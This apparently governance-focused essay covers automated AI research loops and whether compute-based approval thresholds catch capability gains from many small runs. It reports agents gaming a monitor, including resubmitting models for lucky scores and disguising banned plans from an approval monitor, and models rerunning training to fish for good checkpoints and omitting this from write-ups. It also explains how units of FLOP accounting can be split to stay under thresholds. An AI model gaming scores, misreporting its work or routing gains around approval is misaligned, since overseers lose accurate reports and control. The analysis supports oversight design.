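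In this study, AI monitors approved every small run. Before training, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method. One monitor read the code to check that the agent was not using benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers, and another checked that the paper matched the code. Any later edit needed fresh approval, and the scoring program rejected methods that lacked it. This amounts to go/no-go approval with AI models in place of the named people. But the monitors checked only whether a run followed rules that people had already written, not whether it was worth doing or dangerous in some way the rules did not mention.

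Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also beat the untrained model for all ten failures on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and kept their advantage on models up to 4.7 times larger. In most cases they also held up in tests with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents awkward situations to provoke bad behaviour in another.

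After each search, another monitor read the agents' full transcripts. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 transcripts overall. In most of the 39, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, the agent had tried to disguise a banned plan from the monitor that approved runs. None of the methods that the study reported came from these 39 transcripts, though the researchers note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

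For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods, covering seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the people never saw a result and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved every benchmark and passed the checks on general ability, so the agents only had to score above zero. A fairer test would have let the people run experiments for two days as well.

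In a more informative use of the human ideas, the researchers started 30 new searches from one idea each and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. In a further test, on jailbreaks, the researchers gave five agents five different human ideas. The agents began with a wider range of methods, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 attempts.

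In the last experiment, the loop ran on a frontier model instead of small open ones. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after full alignment training.

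That is an impressive result for so little data, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same Petri audit that produced the 65%. The researchers did not test whether the improvement would last through a long RL run on other tasks. The result does show that a short fine-tune can considerably change how a frontier model behaves, and an agent can repeat this kind of fine-tune dozens of times in a weekend.

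### Five minutes of steering

Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* suggests that a person can still add something once the loop is running, even if human ideas don't help. Prolific recruits people for research studies, so it has a stake in the answer.

The company used autoresearch to fine-tune a model of 360 million parameters on pairs of replies, training it to favour the better reply in each pair. Claude Opus 4.7 had 50 experiments of about ten minutes each, five of which failed before the agent did anything. The metric was how often the trained model favoured the better reply in pairs it had not seen. After eight hours, the loop settled on a recipe that scored 0.492, slightly worse than the 0.500 that an untrained model scores by construction.

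The agent had reached 0.508 once, at experiment 18, but could not repeat the result. After that, it kept accepting changes that improved on the previous step but did not get back to its best score. It had noted early on that LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, might be worth trying, but it did not try LoRA in the 40 experiments that followed.

A researcher then opened a conversation with the same model, showed it the results and asked it to assess them and propose something new. Claude suggested LoRA and a filter that kept only pairs in which one reply was clearly better. That scored 0.628, and a variant scored 0.648. The researcher spent about five minutes on this and didn't suggest any techniques.

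Prolific then asked 305 people to compare replies from the different models, without knowing which model had written which. They made 1,507 judgements:

| Model | Metric | Share of comparisons won against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Loop's final recipe | 0.492 | 52.1% |
| First recipe after steering | 0.628 | 66.4% |
| Second recipe after steering | 0.648 | 59.7% |

The 52.1% is indistinguishable from chance, while both steered recipes clearly won. The metric's ranking mostly matched the judges' ranking but differed on first place. Across all the comparisons, the judges ranked the 0.628 recipe highest, although it and the 0.648 recipe were about even head to head. Prolific thinks this is because GPT-4 had labelled the training pairs, and GPT-4 rates longer, more heavily structured replies higher than people do.

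This was one run on one small model, and a different random start might have led the loop to LoRA without help. It is also unclear how much the person mattered, as opposed to the prompt. A script could send "Take stock and propose something new" every 20 experiments, and Prolific suggests testing that. The result is compatible with the August study, where people contributed specific ideas and made no difference. In the weak-to-strong study, too, vaguely pushing agents in different directions helped. Agents seem to have plenty of ideas, but some loops give them little reason to switch from the one they are working on.

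### What the starting decision covers

Someone who starts such a loop decides what counts as an improvement, what the agents may use and, usually, when they must stop. These choices apply to every run, including those nobody looks at. They are more reliable when software enforces them. Karpathy's rule about `prepare.py` is a request to the agent, whereas Chen and colleagues kept their hidden test data under a separate user account that the agents had no permission to read.

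The choice of metric probably matters most. Chen and colleagues deliberately gave agents working on prompt injection only one benchmark. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on another, and it did worse than the untrained model on a third. The agents had improved the score they were given, and more care over individual runs would not have corrected the flaw in the setup.

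A person can also prevent a bad outcome by foreseeing it. Before a week-long search on a 32-billion-parameter model, the researchers expected agents to discover that refusing more requests is an easy way to look safe, so they added a check for it. The highest-scoring submission got 48 points and would have won without the check, but it refused harmless requests more often than the original model did. The best submission that passed scored less than 22.

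Other losses got past the checks. Scores for following instructions fell under all ten of the winning methods in the main study, by roughly 10 to 12 points for half of them. The test was too small to tell drops of that size from noise, so the methods passed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check could rule out a collapse but not a smaller decline. Skills that no benchmark covered could also have declined unnoticed.

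All of these loops also need a score that a program can compute. Much alignment research, such as working out whether an argument for a model's safety is sound, has no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research on such questions could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. This could happen even if no agent tried to sabotage the work. In that case, a person who approved a reasonable plan at the start would still receive a wrong answer stated with high confidence.

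The starting decision also doesn't settle which results to adopt. In the weak-to-strong study, scores rose for five days, but when people then picked an idea and tested it on Sonnet 4, it made no measurable difference. Karpathy expects the leading AI companies to use swarms of agents in much the same way, moving the best ideas up to larger and larger models. In the version Kahn quotes, Karpathy says "humans (optionally) contribute on the edges".

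## How gains add up below a per-run threshold

Suppose agents spend a month testing changes to a training method, and none of their runs is large enough to need approval. The company's models could still become much stronger as a result, provided that four things are true:

1. Small runs find real improvements.
2. The improvements combine, so that many of them together save far more than any one of them.
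3. They carry over from small models to large ones.
4. They reach working systems without a run that needs approval, or they make an approved run stronger than its size suggests.

Capability can then rise while every run stays below the threshold, or while the runs above it stay the same size as last year's. The argument needs all four premises. For instance, if improvements did not carry over to large models, agents would improve only small models.

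### The arithmetic

A company can raise effective compute (computation times efficiency) by using more chips or by finding a training method that needs fewer of them. Suppose agents find twenty changes, each of which cuts the computation needed to reach a given loss by 0.6%. The new method then needs

$$0.994^{20} \approx 0.89$$

of the original computation. That is a cut of 11%, about what Karpathy's two-day loop achieved with roughly twenty changes. If five more rounds do equally well, the figure falls to $0.89^6 \approx 0.50$, and a run of unchanged size produces a model that used to take a run twice as large.

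| Rounds | Computation needed for the same loss | Old run that an unchanged run now matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 1.12 times its size |
| 2 | 79% | 1.26 times |
| 4 | 63% | 1.59 times |
| 6 | 50% | 2.01 times |

If a company's approval threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP needs no approval either before or after the six rounds. But after them, that run can achieve what previously took 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have required approval.

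*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the training computation of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that pace it doubles about every six months, so six good rounds of experiments, which together amount to a doubling, are worth about half a year of growth in training computation.

The calculation generously assumes that every round saves as much as the one before. If each round instead saved half as much as the last, the total saving would never exceed 21%, however many rounds the agents ran. Karpathy's loop was also improving a recipe for matching a 2019 model, whereas a leading company has probably already found most of the easy gains in its main recipe. But such a company also has thousands of agents and far more than one chip.

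### Real improvements and lucky ones

If a team trains the same small model twice with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data, the two scores will differ slightly. Suppose this noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.002 bits per byte, and an agent tries 700 changes that have no effect. The best of 700 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.1 standard deviations from the mean, so the best-scoring change would look about 0.006 bits per byte better than the baseline. A loop that keeps every new best score would accept around six of the 700 changes.

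The remedy is to run the winners again with fresh seeds. On average, a useless change then scores the same as the baseline, and the mean of ten seeds has noise of about 0.0006. Only the promising changes need this, so retesting the best twenty ten times each adds 200 runs to the original 700. Fresh seeds don't rule out changes that happen to suit one test text, but testing on held-out data, which the search never used, guards against keeping them.

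Small real gains are harder to deal with than large false ones. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the reducible part of the loss fell roughly as $C^{-0.093}$. On such a curve, saving 0.6% of the computation lowers the loss by less than 0.06%, or about 0.0005 bits per byte on a score near 1. That is a quarter of the noise assumed above. To distinguish it from zero with reasonable confidence, a team would need about 130 runs with the change and 130 without. The example of twenty equal gains of 0.6% is therefore a simplification. A real loop would more likely find a few larger gains, some small ones and some apparent gains that are due to chance. Still, agents could run the repeats needed to test a small gain, since 260 five-minute runs would take one chip 22 hours and cost about 43 dollars at 2 dollars per chip-hour.

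However, they may not do the repeating honestly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether agents can discover a new training technique on their own. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, each got 3,000 chip-hours, a strong existing method to improve on and no internet access. At the chip speed assumed earlier, that is about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per model, roughly 1/9,000 of the compute used to pretrain Llama 3.1.

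Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to matching SDPO. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but it slowed training considerably. The figure was 15% at similar running times and counting only the part within the rules. Even that part seems to have come from existing methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models nevertheless reported better results than they had earned. They deliberately reran nearly identical training runs and kept the ones that scored well by chance. The best of ten identical runs lies about 1.5 standard deviations above their average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out. The transcripts show that both models recognised that this would inflate their scores. A person who read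 only the write-ups would have approved two useless changes to the main recipe, or at least given them too much consideration.

The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 did not close the gap, even though they had apparently memorised the SDPO paper during training. Astra built its entry on a partial reimplementation of SDPO without disclosing it, and got the highest score of any model but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks.

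InnovationEval covers only one technique and tests for a much larger step than the accumulation argument needs. Agents do better when the goal is just to lower a number. An Amazon press release reports that an automated research system built by the startup Recursive beat the records on NanoChat and NanoGPT Speedrun, two contests in training small language models quickly. One of those records came from two years of human competition. Amazon was announcing a $410 million deal with Recursive at the time, so it had reason to present the result favorably, but the result is consistent with Karpathy's. The evidence for small improvements is good as long as somebody reruns the winners, but it is still weak for larger inventions by unattended agents.

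### When gains overlap

The arithmetic multiplies savings together, which assumes that each change saves the same fraction whatever else is in the recipe. That assumption is often wrong. For example, if two changes both make training more stable, the second one added has less instability left to remove.

Gundlach and colleagues measured this with ablations. In a small language model, they varied widely used training components, such as normalisation and the choice of optimizer, one at a time and recorded how much computation it took to reach a fixed loss. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the network design that the Transformer replaced. When the researchers combined the components, it was 7.9 times as efficient.

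These savings multiply, so a logarithmic scale is the natural one for comparing them. On that scale, 7.9 is about two thirds of the way from 1 to 21.7. If the rounds in the table overlapped to the same degree, halving the computation would take nine rounds instead of six.

This discount matters when many agents search separately against the same baseline and somebody adds up the gains they report. A company with thousands of agents will be in that position most of the time. Autoresearch doesn't need the discount because it tests each change on top of all the changes it has already kept, so its measurements include the overlap. Karpathy's 11% came from applying all the changes at once, so it includes the overlap too. It makes sense to test separately found changes together, but that test can be another small run that nobody has to approve.

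### From small models to large ones

The loss curve from earlier, $L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-b}$, gives a precise meaning to "carrying over". Suppose a new method has the same floor $L_\infty$ but different constants $a'$ and $b'$. Setting the two losses equal gives the factor by which the new method cuts the computation of an old run of size $C$:

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{a'}\right)^{1/b'} C^{\,1-b/b'}$$

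If $b' = b$, the exponent of $C$ is zero and the saving is the same at every size, so a team can measure it on a model that trains in five minutes. The saving grows with the size of the run if $b'$ is larger than $b$, and shrinks and eventually becomes a loss if $b'$ is smaller.

To find out which case is typical, Gundlach and colleagues trained models at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. They compared a modern Transformer with an older-style one, made by reversing four common changes introduced since 2017. The two had nearly the same $b$, so savings from ordinary refinements like these should hold in large runs as well as small ones, as the accumulation argument requires.

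By contrast, the gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers grew with scale. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Extrapolating the curves to 2023 training budgets implies a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a new rule for dividing computation between parameters and data, adds another factor of 3.7 at that scale. Together, these two advances account for 88% of the efficiency gains that the researchers could reconstruct up to 2023, measured in logarithms. The other gains they counted combine to a factor of 2.6.

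Halving the computation requires a gain of a factor of 2, which is nearly three quarters of 2.6 on a logarithmic scale. Agents would therefore have to find most of the 2.6 again, in recipes that already contain the published refinements. The 2.6 leaves out better training data, which the researchers think could give up to a factor of 3, and better tokenizers. It also leaves out any refinements that companies have kept secret, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) raises the possibility that frontier developers in particular have done this. There is probably more to find than 2.6 suggests, but the record gives little evidence that small refinements keep accumulating at a constant rate.

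Small runs can also lead an agent to reject good ideas. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm could do worse than its rival at small scale but better at large scale. Autoresearch would discard such a change after five minutes. A loop of small runs is therefore worst at recognising the improvements most likely to transform a model.

All of this extrapolates from very small models to budgets of about 10²² FLOP, and the factor of 352 is sensitive to small errors in $b$. The study also covers only pretraining, and there is less evidence about later stages of training. The method agents found in the weak-to-strong study made no measurable difference on Claude Sonnet 4, while the methods Chen and colleagues reported kept their advantage on models up to 4.7 times larger.

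### Improvements that need no large run

A better pretraining recipe does nothing until somebody pretrains a model with it. Other improvements can go straight into an existing system.

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can change a frontier model's behaviour considerably, as the 2,400 examples that Claude Sonnet 5 assembled did for a checkpoint of Opus 4.8. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Tang, 2026) describes a method in which a model improves with no teacher except itself. The model designs workflows for a team of its own copies, evaluates how well they do on open-ended tasks, and keeps the best designs. The model is then fine-tuned on records of the team's work. After two cycles, a model of 27 billion parameters achieved 1.2 to 1.6 times the performance per token of output on four benchmarks. Part of the gain comes from shorter output, so it doesn't mean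 that the model could do tasks 1.6 times as hard. But a company pays for output by the token, and a model that needs fewer tokens can do more work on the same chips.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose a company uses a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B to write a billion tokens of worked solutions, then trains a 3-billion-parameter student on them. Writing the solutions takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the training takes about 2 × 10¹⁹. The total is less than the "larger trial" in the first table of run sizes, and about 1/46,000 of the compute used to pretrain the teacher. A student rarely surpasses its teacher overall, but it can come close on a narrow range of tasks, and the company can run far more copies of it because each one needs much less compute. The student's ability on those tasks comes from the teacher's large training run,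 and the people who approved that run may never have considered the student.

An agent's abilities also depend on its harness, the software around the model that controls what it reads, remembers and tries next. Changing the harness involves no training. The clearest case is AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, described in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

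AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets a piece of code, a score to improve and a fixed budget in dollars, which covers the model's tokens and the cost of running the code. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's own software and tests the new version on a set of research tasks. An agent's grade is the average score of the solutions it submits, measured on data the agent never sees. The system keeps a rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far. Every version gets the same budget, so a new one cannot raise its grade by spending more.

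In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Luck can inflate the best of 99 noisy grades, just as it can the best of 700 runs, so the tests on four outside benchmarks matter more. The final agent matched or beat the human-engineered one on all four, including on a weather-forecasting problem unlike anything in the search. On a separate set of tasks, the rate at which the agents exploited the scoring also fell from 55% to 32%, although nobody had selected for that.

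Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote the software and Gemini 3 Flash ran the research agent, and neither model's weights changed. Some of the test tasks involved training small models, but only to produce a score. Reviewers approving training runs would therefore have had nothing to catch, even though the process produced a better agent for running experiments.

It is less certain that improved agents are better at making further improvements. Throughout the eight days, the human-engineered agent did the rewriting. When the researchers gave that job to one of the improved agents, it also found improvements, but the results were too noisy to show whether it did the job any better, and further runs were too expensive.

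Gains from improving an agent's harness, the software around its model, appear to carry over to other models. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, 2026) reports an agent whose harness evolved around GPT-5 mini. With the larger GPT-5, the agent matched the best human-engineered agents on a benchmark of repairs to real software. *SoL-Pi* (Han, 2026) used automated research loops to find changes that cut an agent's token traffic by 45% to 49% and its cost by about a third, at similar performance, with two frontier models. A company could then get about 50% more agent work for the same money.

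### Does everything still pass through a large run?

Someone who trusts the present system can accept most of this and still think that approval works. On this view, small runs are only preparation, because the most important gains, such as a new network design, appear at full strength only in a large run. A company would therefore have to do a large run to benefit, and that run would need approval.

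The record of pretraining supports this objection. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers an extreme version of it as a formula, in which $A$ is the quality of the available algorithms, $T$ the training computation and $K$ the resulting capability (the paper uses a different letter):

$$K = \min(A, T) \times T$$

With $T = 10$, raising $A$ from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until $T$ grows too. If real training worked this way, then however much a million agents improved the algorithms, the company would still need a larger run to get the benefit, and whoever controlled that run would control whether it did.

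But the same paper suggests another reason why past advances helped large runs more. Companies expected to have more computation every year, so they looked for methods that would use it. If approval made large runs scarce or slow, researchers would have a reason to direct their agents towards methods that work well in small ones.

Approvers also have to notice these gains. After six good rounds, a proposed run may have twice the effective compute of the last one, even though it is the same size, costs the same and takes the same ten weeks. Anyone who judges it by size will think it repeats something the company has already done safely. Companies can forecast the model's loss, which would reveal the difference, so this problem is fairly easy to solve for pretraining. Forecasting works less well for RL, because pretraining loss does not capture RL's effects.

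Reasoning models, which RL trains to work through a problem at length before answering, show how much a model can improve after its large run. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to such models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, though it made the models much more expensive to use. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. The RL runs behind them were not necessarily small, so this isn't evidence that an approval threshold would have missed them, although a threshold set for pretraining could have.

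The objection therefore holds up well for pretraining, provided the approvers see a capability forecast as well as the run's size. It does not hold for a fine-tune, a distilled student or a new harness, because each starts from a model that somebody has already approved.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

If small improvements were adding up in this way, a company's models should be improving faster than its training compute alone would explain. METR's assessment of Anthropic is directly relevant to whether this is happening.

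Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR made its estimate. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. It had no access to the unreleased models and, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), had not asked for it.

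The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted one rate of growth to scores between March 2024 and October 2025 and another to scores since then, and compared the two. The comparison depended heavily on scores for unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that scores for the public models alone would fit a single jump, with no lasting change in the rate of growth.

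| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The interval in the first row is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The range in the second row comes from changing assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, and METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The drop to 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Anthropic's progress had also been relatively slow before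 late 2025, which makes a normal pace afterwards look fast.

METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence that Anthropic redacted. According to METR, Anthropic said the redactions targeted information that could speed up other developers. METR's team was not unanimous.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors had more influence in late 2025. In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, and now try far more ideas. This is the mechanism behind the accumulation argument. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very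 loose evidence.

A factor of 12 for people and 2 for models may sound contradictory. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how they could fit together. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.) Let $g_T$ be the former growth rate of training computation and $g_A$ that of efficiency. If total growth doubles while training computation grows as before, efficiency must grow $m$ times as fast, where

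$$g_T + m\,g_A = 2\,(g_T + g_A), \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = 2 + \frac{g_T}{g_A}$$

Cotra puts $m$ at perhaps 2.5 to 3, which assumes that training computation supplied between a third and a half of the earlier growth. Cotra then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are uncertain. Finding efficiency gains takes both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computation does not grow any faster, the work has to speed up by the square of that range, or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settles on around 10. That is close to the staff's 12, but with this many assumptions the estimate could easily have been 5 or 20.

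The assumption about computation for experiments deserves the most suspicion. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation that trains the models, which is a separate matter from the computation that tests ideas for them. A company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test would want to give them more chips, as Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues. Tadepalli uses a model in which

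$$\text{progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{experiment computation}^{0.45}$$

With these exponents, doubling the rate of progress takes 3.5 times the labour if the number of chips stays the same, but only twice the labour if the chips double too. Once Tadepalli allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. The estimate depends on how much extra computation Anthropic's researchers received, which the company has not published. If it is roughly right, the acceleration depends more on small experiments and less on the agents that launch them than METR's 80% suggests.

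Anthropic's own estimates have been close to METR's. In a public report in August, the company said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. A doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

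None of the public figures separates improvements that came from thousands of small runs from those that came from a few large ones. METR saw estimates of Anthropic's algorithmic progress but could not publish them. Those estimates would be more direct evidence about the halving in the arithmetic than any benchmark. METR also gives no breakdown by stage of training. It does report that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". Most of the speedup in October therefore probably came from agents working for researchers who still chose which results to use.

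## What should count as one run

A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is incomplete until the company decides which computation to add up. It could count any of these:

- a single job
- a model's whole ancestry, meaning all the computation behind a checkpoint, including data that other models made or graded
- a research programme, meaning the runs that serve one question under one budget
- everything that one agent or team of agents launches
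- everything launched in a given period

Suppose that 1,000 agents launch 100,000 runs in a month, each using 10²⁰ FLOP. A run of that size trains a one-billion-parameter model on about 17 billion tokens. At the chip speed and price assumed earlier, it takes ten chips about seven hours and costs $139. Together, the runs occupy 10,000 chips for 29 days, cost about $14 million and use 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company requires approval from 10²⁵ FLOP (a figure chosen only for illustration), the total reaches the threshold, but each run uses only 1/100,000 of that amount.

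### Jobs and their ancestors

The single job is the easiest unit to apply, because the software that assigns chips already records when each job started, when it stopped and how many chips it had. It catches a large run submitted as one job, but large runs rarely run as one continuous job, even when nobody is trying to split them. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of pretraining Llama 3.1 405B, so on average the run went less than three hours without stopping. If each continuous stretch counted as a separate run, each would come to about 6 × 10²² FLOP. A sensible company would treat a restart as part of the same run, but that requires tracing where the weights came from.

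Counting ancestry takes this further. For a checkpoint $m$, the ancestral computation is

$$A(m) = \sum_{j \in J(m)} C_j$$

where $C_j$ is the total FLOP of job $j$, and $J(m)$ is the set of jobs whose weights or outputs went into $m$, directly or through other models. If the 100,000 runs train separate models from scratch, each model's ancestry is just its own 10²⁰ FLOP, and none needs approval.

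Now suppose each run loads the weights the last one saved and trains them further. On 10,000 chips a run would last 25 seconds, so saving and loading would waste a lot of time. But 29 daily runs of about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP would have the same effect, and no single job would come near the threshold. The final checkpoint's ancestry is 10²⁵ FLOP plus whatever came before the first run, so adding up its FLOP would count the series the same way as one long run.

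The sum also works if the runs branch from one checkpoint and an agent merges the branches by averaging their weights, as long as each job counts only once. If the original checkpoint took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the branches together took 10²⁵, the merged model's total is 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A program that added up the totals of all 100,000 branches would count the original checkpoint 100,000 times and get 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

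Branches that stay separate are harder to handle. Each fine-tune of that checkpoint totals just over 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including its ancestors' training, so none needs approval. If the agents start from Llama 3.1 405B instead, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, all 100,000 fine-tunes need approval. The starting model decides the result, whatever the run itself does. The company could count only the computation added since the last approval, but then each branch adds 10²⁰ FLOP and none needs approval, however much it changes the model's behaviour.

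Counting compute by ancestry also leaves out the compute spent on selection. If an agent keeps the best of 100,000 branches and deletes the rest, the winner's weights come from the original checkpoint and one small run, although finding it took 10²⁵ FLOP. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that developers could game a count that leaves out discarded branches. It proposes including everything a developer spends on the way to the final system, including the training of any teacher model. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model that it partly learned from.

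To count ancestry, a company has to store a list with each checkpoint of its parents, its training data, and the models that wrote or graded that data. If one entry is missing, the company can't trace the ancestry behind that entry. The list is more reliable if the software that saves the checkpoint writes it instead of the agent.

### Purpose, launcher and period

Counting by programme groups runs by their purpose. If all 100,000 runs test data filters for the company's next model under one budget, they form one programme that uses 10²⁵ FLOP and needs approval, even if they share no weights. But the boundary of a programme is easy to move. If a research manager gave each of ten kinds of filter its own budget, simply to keep the work organised, the company would have ten programmes of 10²⁴ FLOP, none of which would need approval.

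This unit requires a written question, a budget and a programme code on every job. Someone also has to check the codes, because agents will usually fill them in for the jobs they launch. Casper and colleagues propose itemised reports that would supply much of this information, including the purpose of each activity, how its total was calculated and why anything was left out. They designed the reports for regulators, who could read them after the work was done, but a company approving a programme before it starts needs the same information as a forecast.

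Counting by agent helps reveal when one agent uses far more chips than its task requires, but it works less well as a measure of research. In the example, each agent launches 100 runs totalling 10²² FLOP, so a team of 25 uses 2.5 × 10²³, a fortieth of the threshold. Agents also have no fixed identity, since one can end its session and start another, or pass work to copies of itself. Each job therefore needs a label showing which person the work is ultimately for, and every agent has to pass that label on to the agents it starts. Even then, the count doesn't include findings that teams share through a forum or code base.

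A total for the whole company over 30 days includes all 100,000 runs, no matter who launched them or why. It needs the least record-keeping, because the company only has to know how many chips were training models and for how long. An outsider could roughly check the total against the number of chips the company owns. But 100,000 chips in constant use reach 10²⁵ FLOP every 2.9 days, so a large company would exceed the threshold all the time and the approvers would learn little from it. A threshold high enough to avoid this would measure how busy the company was. Fixed months would also let a project that starts mid-month split its total between two months. A rolling window, which always covers the last 30 days, prevents that.

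The table shows the largest total each unit produces in three versions of the example. In the last, the small runs share only findings, which another team uses the following month in one pretraining run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Unit | Separate small models | One model, continued 100,000 times | Small models, then a large run using the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single job | 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ | 9 × 10²⁴ |
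| Ancestry | 10²⁰ | 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| Programme | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Team of 25 agents | 2.5 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| 30 days, whole company | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |

### When the runs share only findings

In the last column, no weights pass from the small models to the large one. An agent reads the results, changes a few settings in the main recipe and deletes the models. The large run then starts from random weights, and its ancestry totals 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold.

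The programme total of 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP is a reason to look at the experiments. But a FLOP count doesn't measure the efficiency gains they produce, so the total would be the same if all 100,000 had failed.

A search that uses little compute can also find a lot. Karpathy's 700 or so five-minute runs found the changes behind the 11% saving, and together they used at most about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at the same assumed chip speed, which is less than one run in this example. If a company added that compute to the ancestry of every model that used the changes, no model's total would change noticeably.

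It's also unclear how to count the compute behind a finding that several models use. If the company added the 10²⁵ FLOP of experiments only to the first model's total, the second model would benefit without any of that compute being counted toward it. If it added the full amount to each model's total, ten models would appear to have used 10²⁶ FLOP of experiments. The same problem arises when many models are trained from one checkpoint, but then the compute added to each total at least went into training that model's weights.

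*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a definition of ancestry broad enough to include findings. Its "compute causal graph" contains every earlier computation whose result, if changed, could have changed the model's output, including an experiment that led an agent to choose a different learning rate. The graph extends back to the point where a person significantly changed the input. If agents constantly read one another's results, the graph could soon include most of the company's experiments, and its total compute would depend heavily on where people had intervened.

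*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) suggests a correction for some of these cases. When a developer reuses an existing model to train a new one, regulators would allow for a compute saving of up to about ten times when comparing the total with a threshold. A reused model that took 10²⁴ FLOP could then count as 10²⁵. This is workable because experiments give some idea of how much reuse saves. Nobody could set such a factor in advance for findings in general, because the saving depends on what the agents find.

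### How the EU and California add up computation

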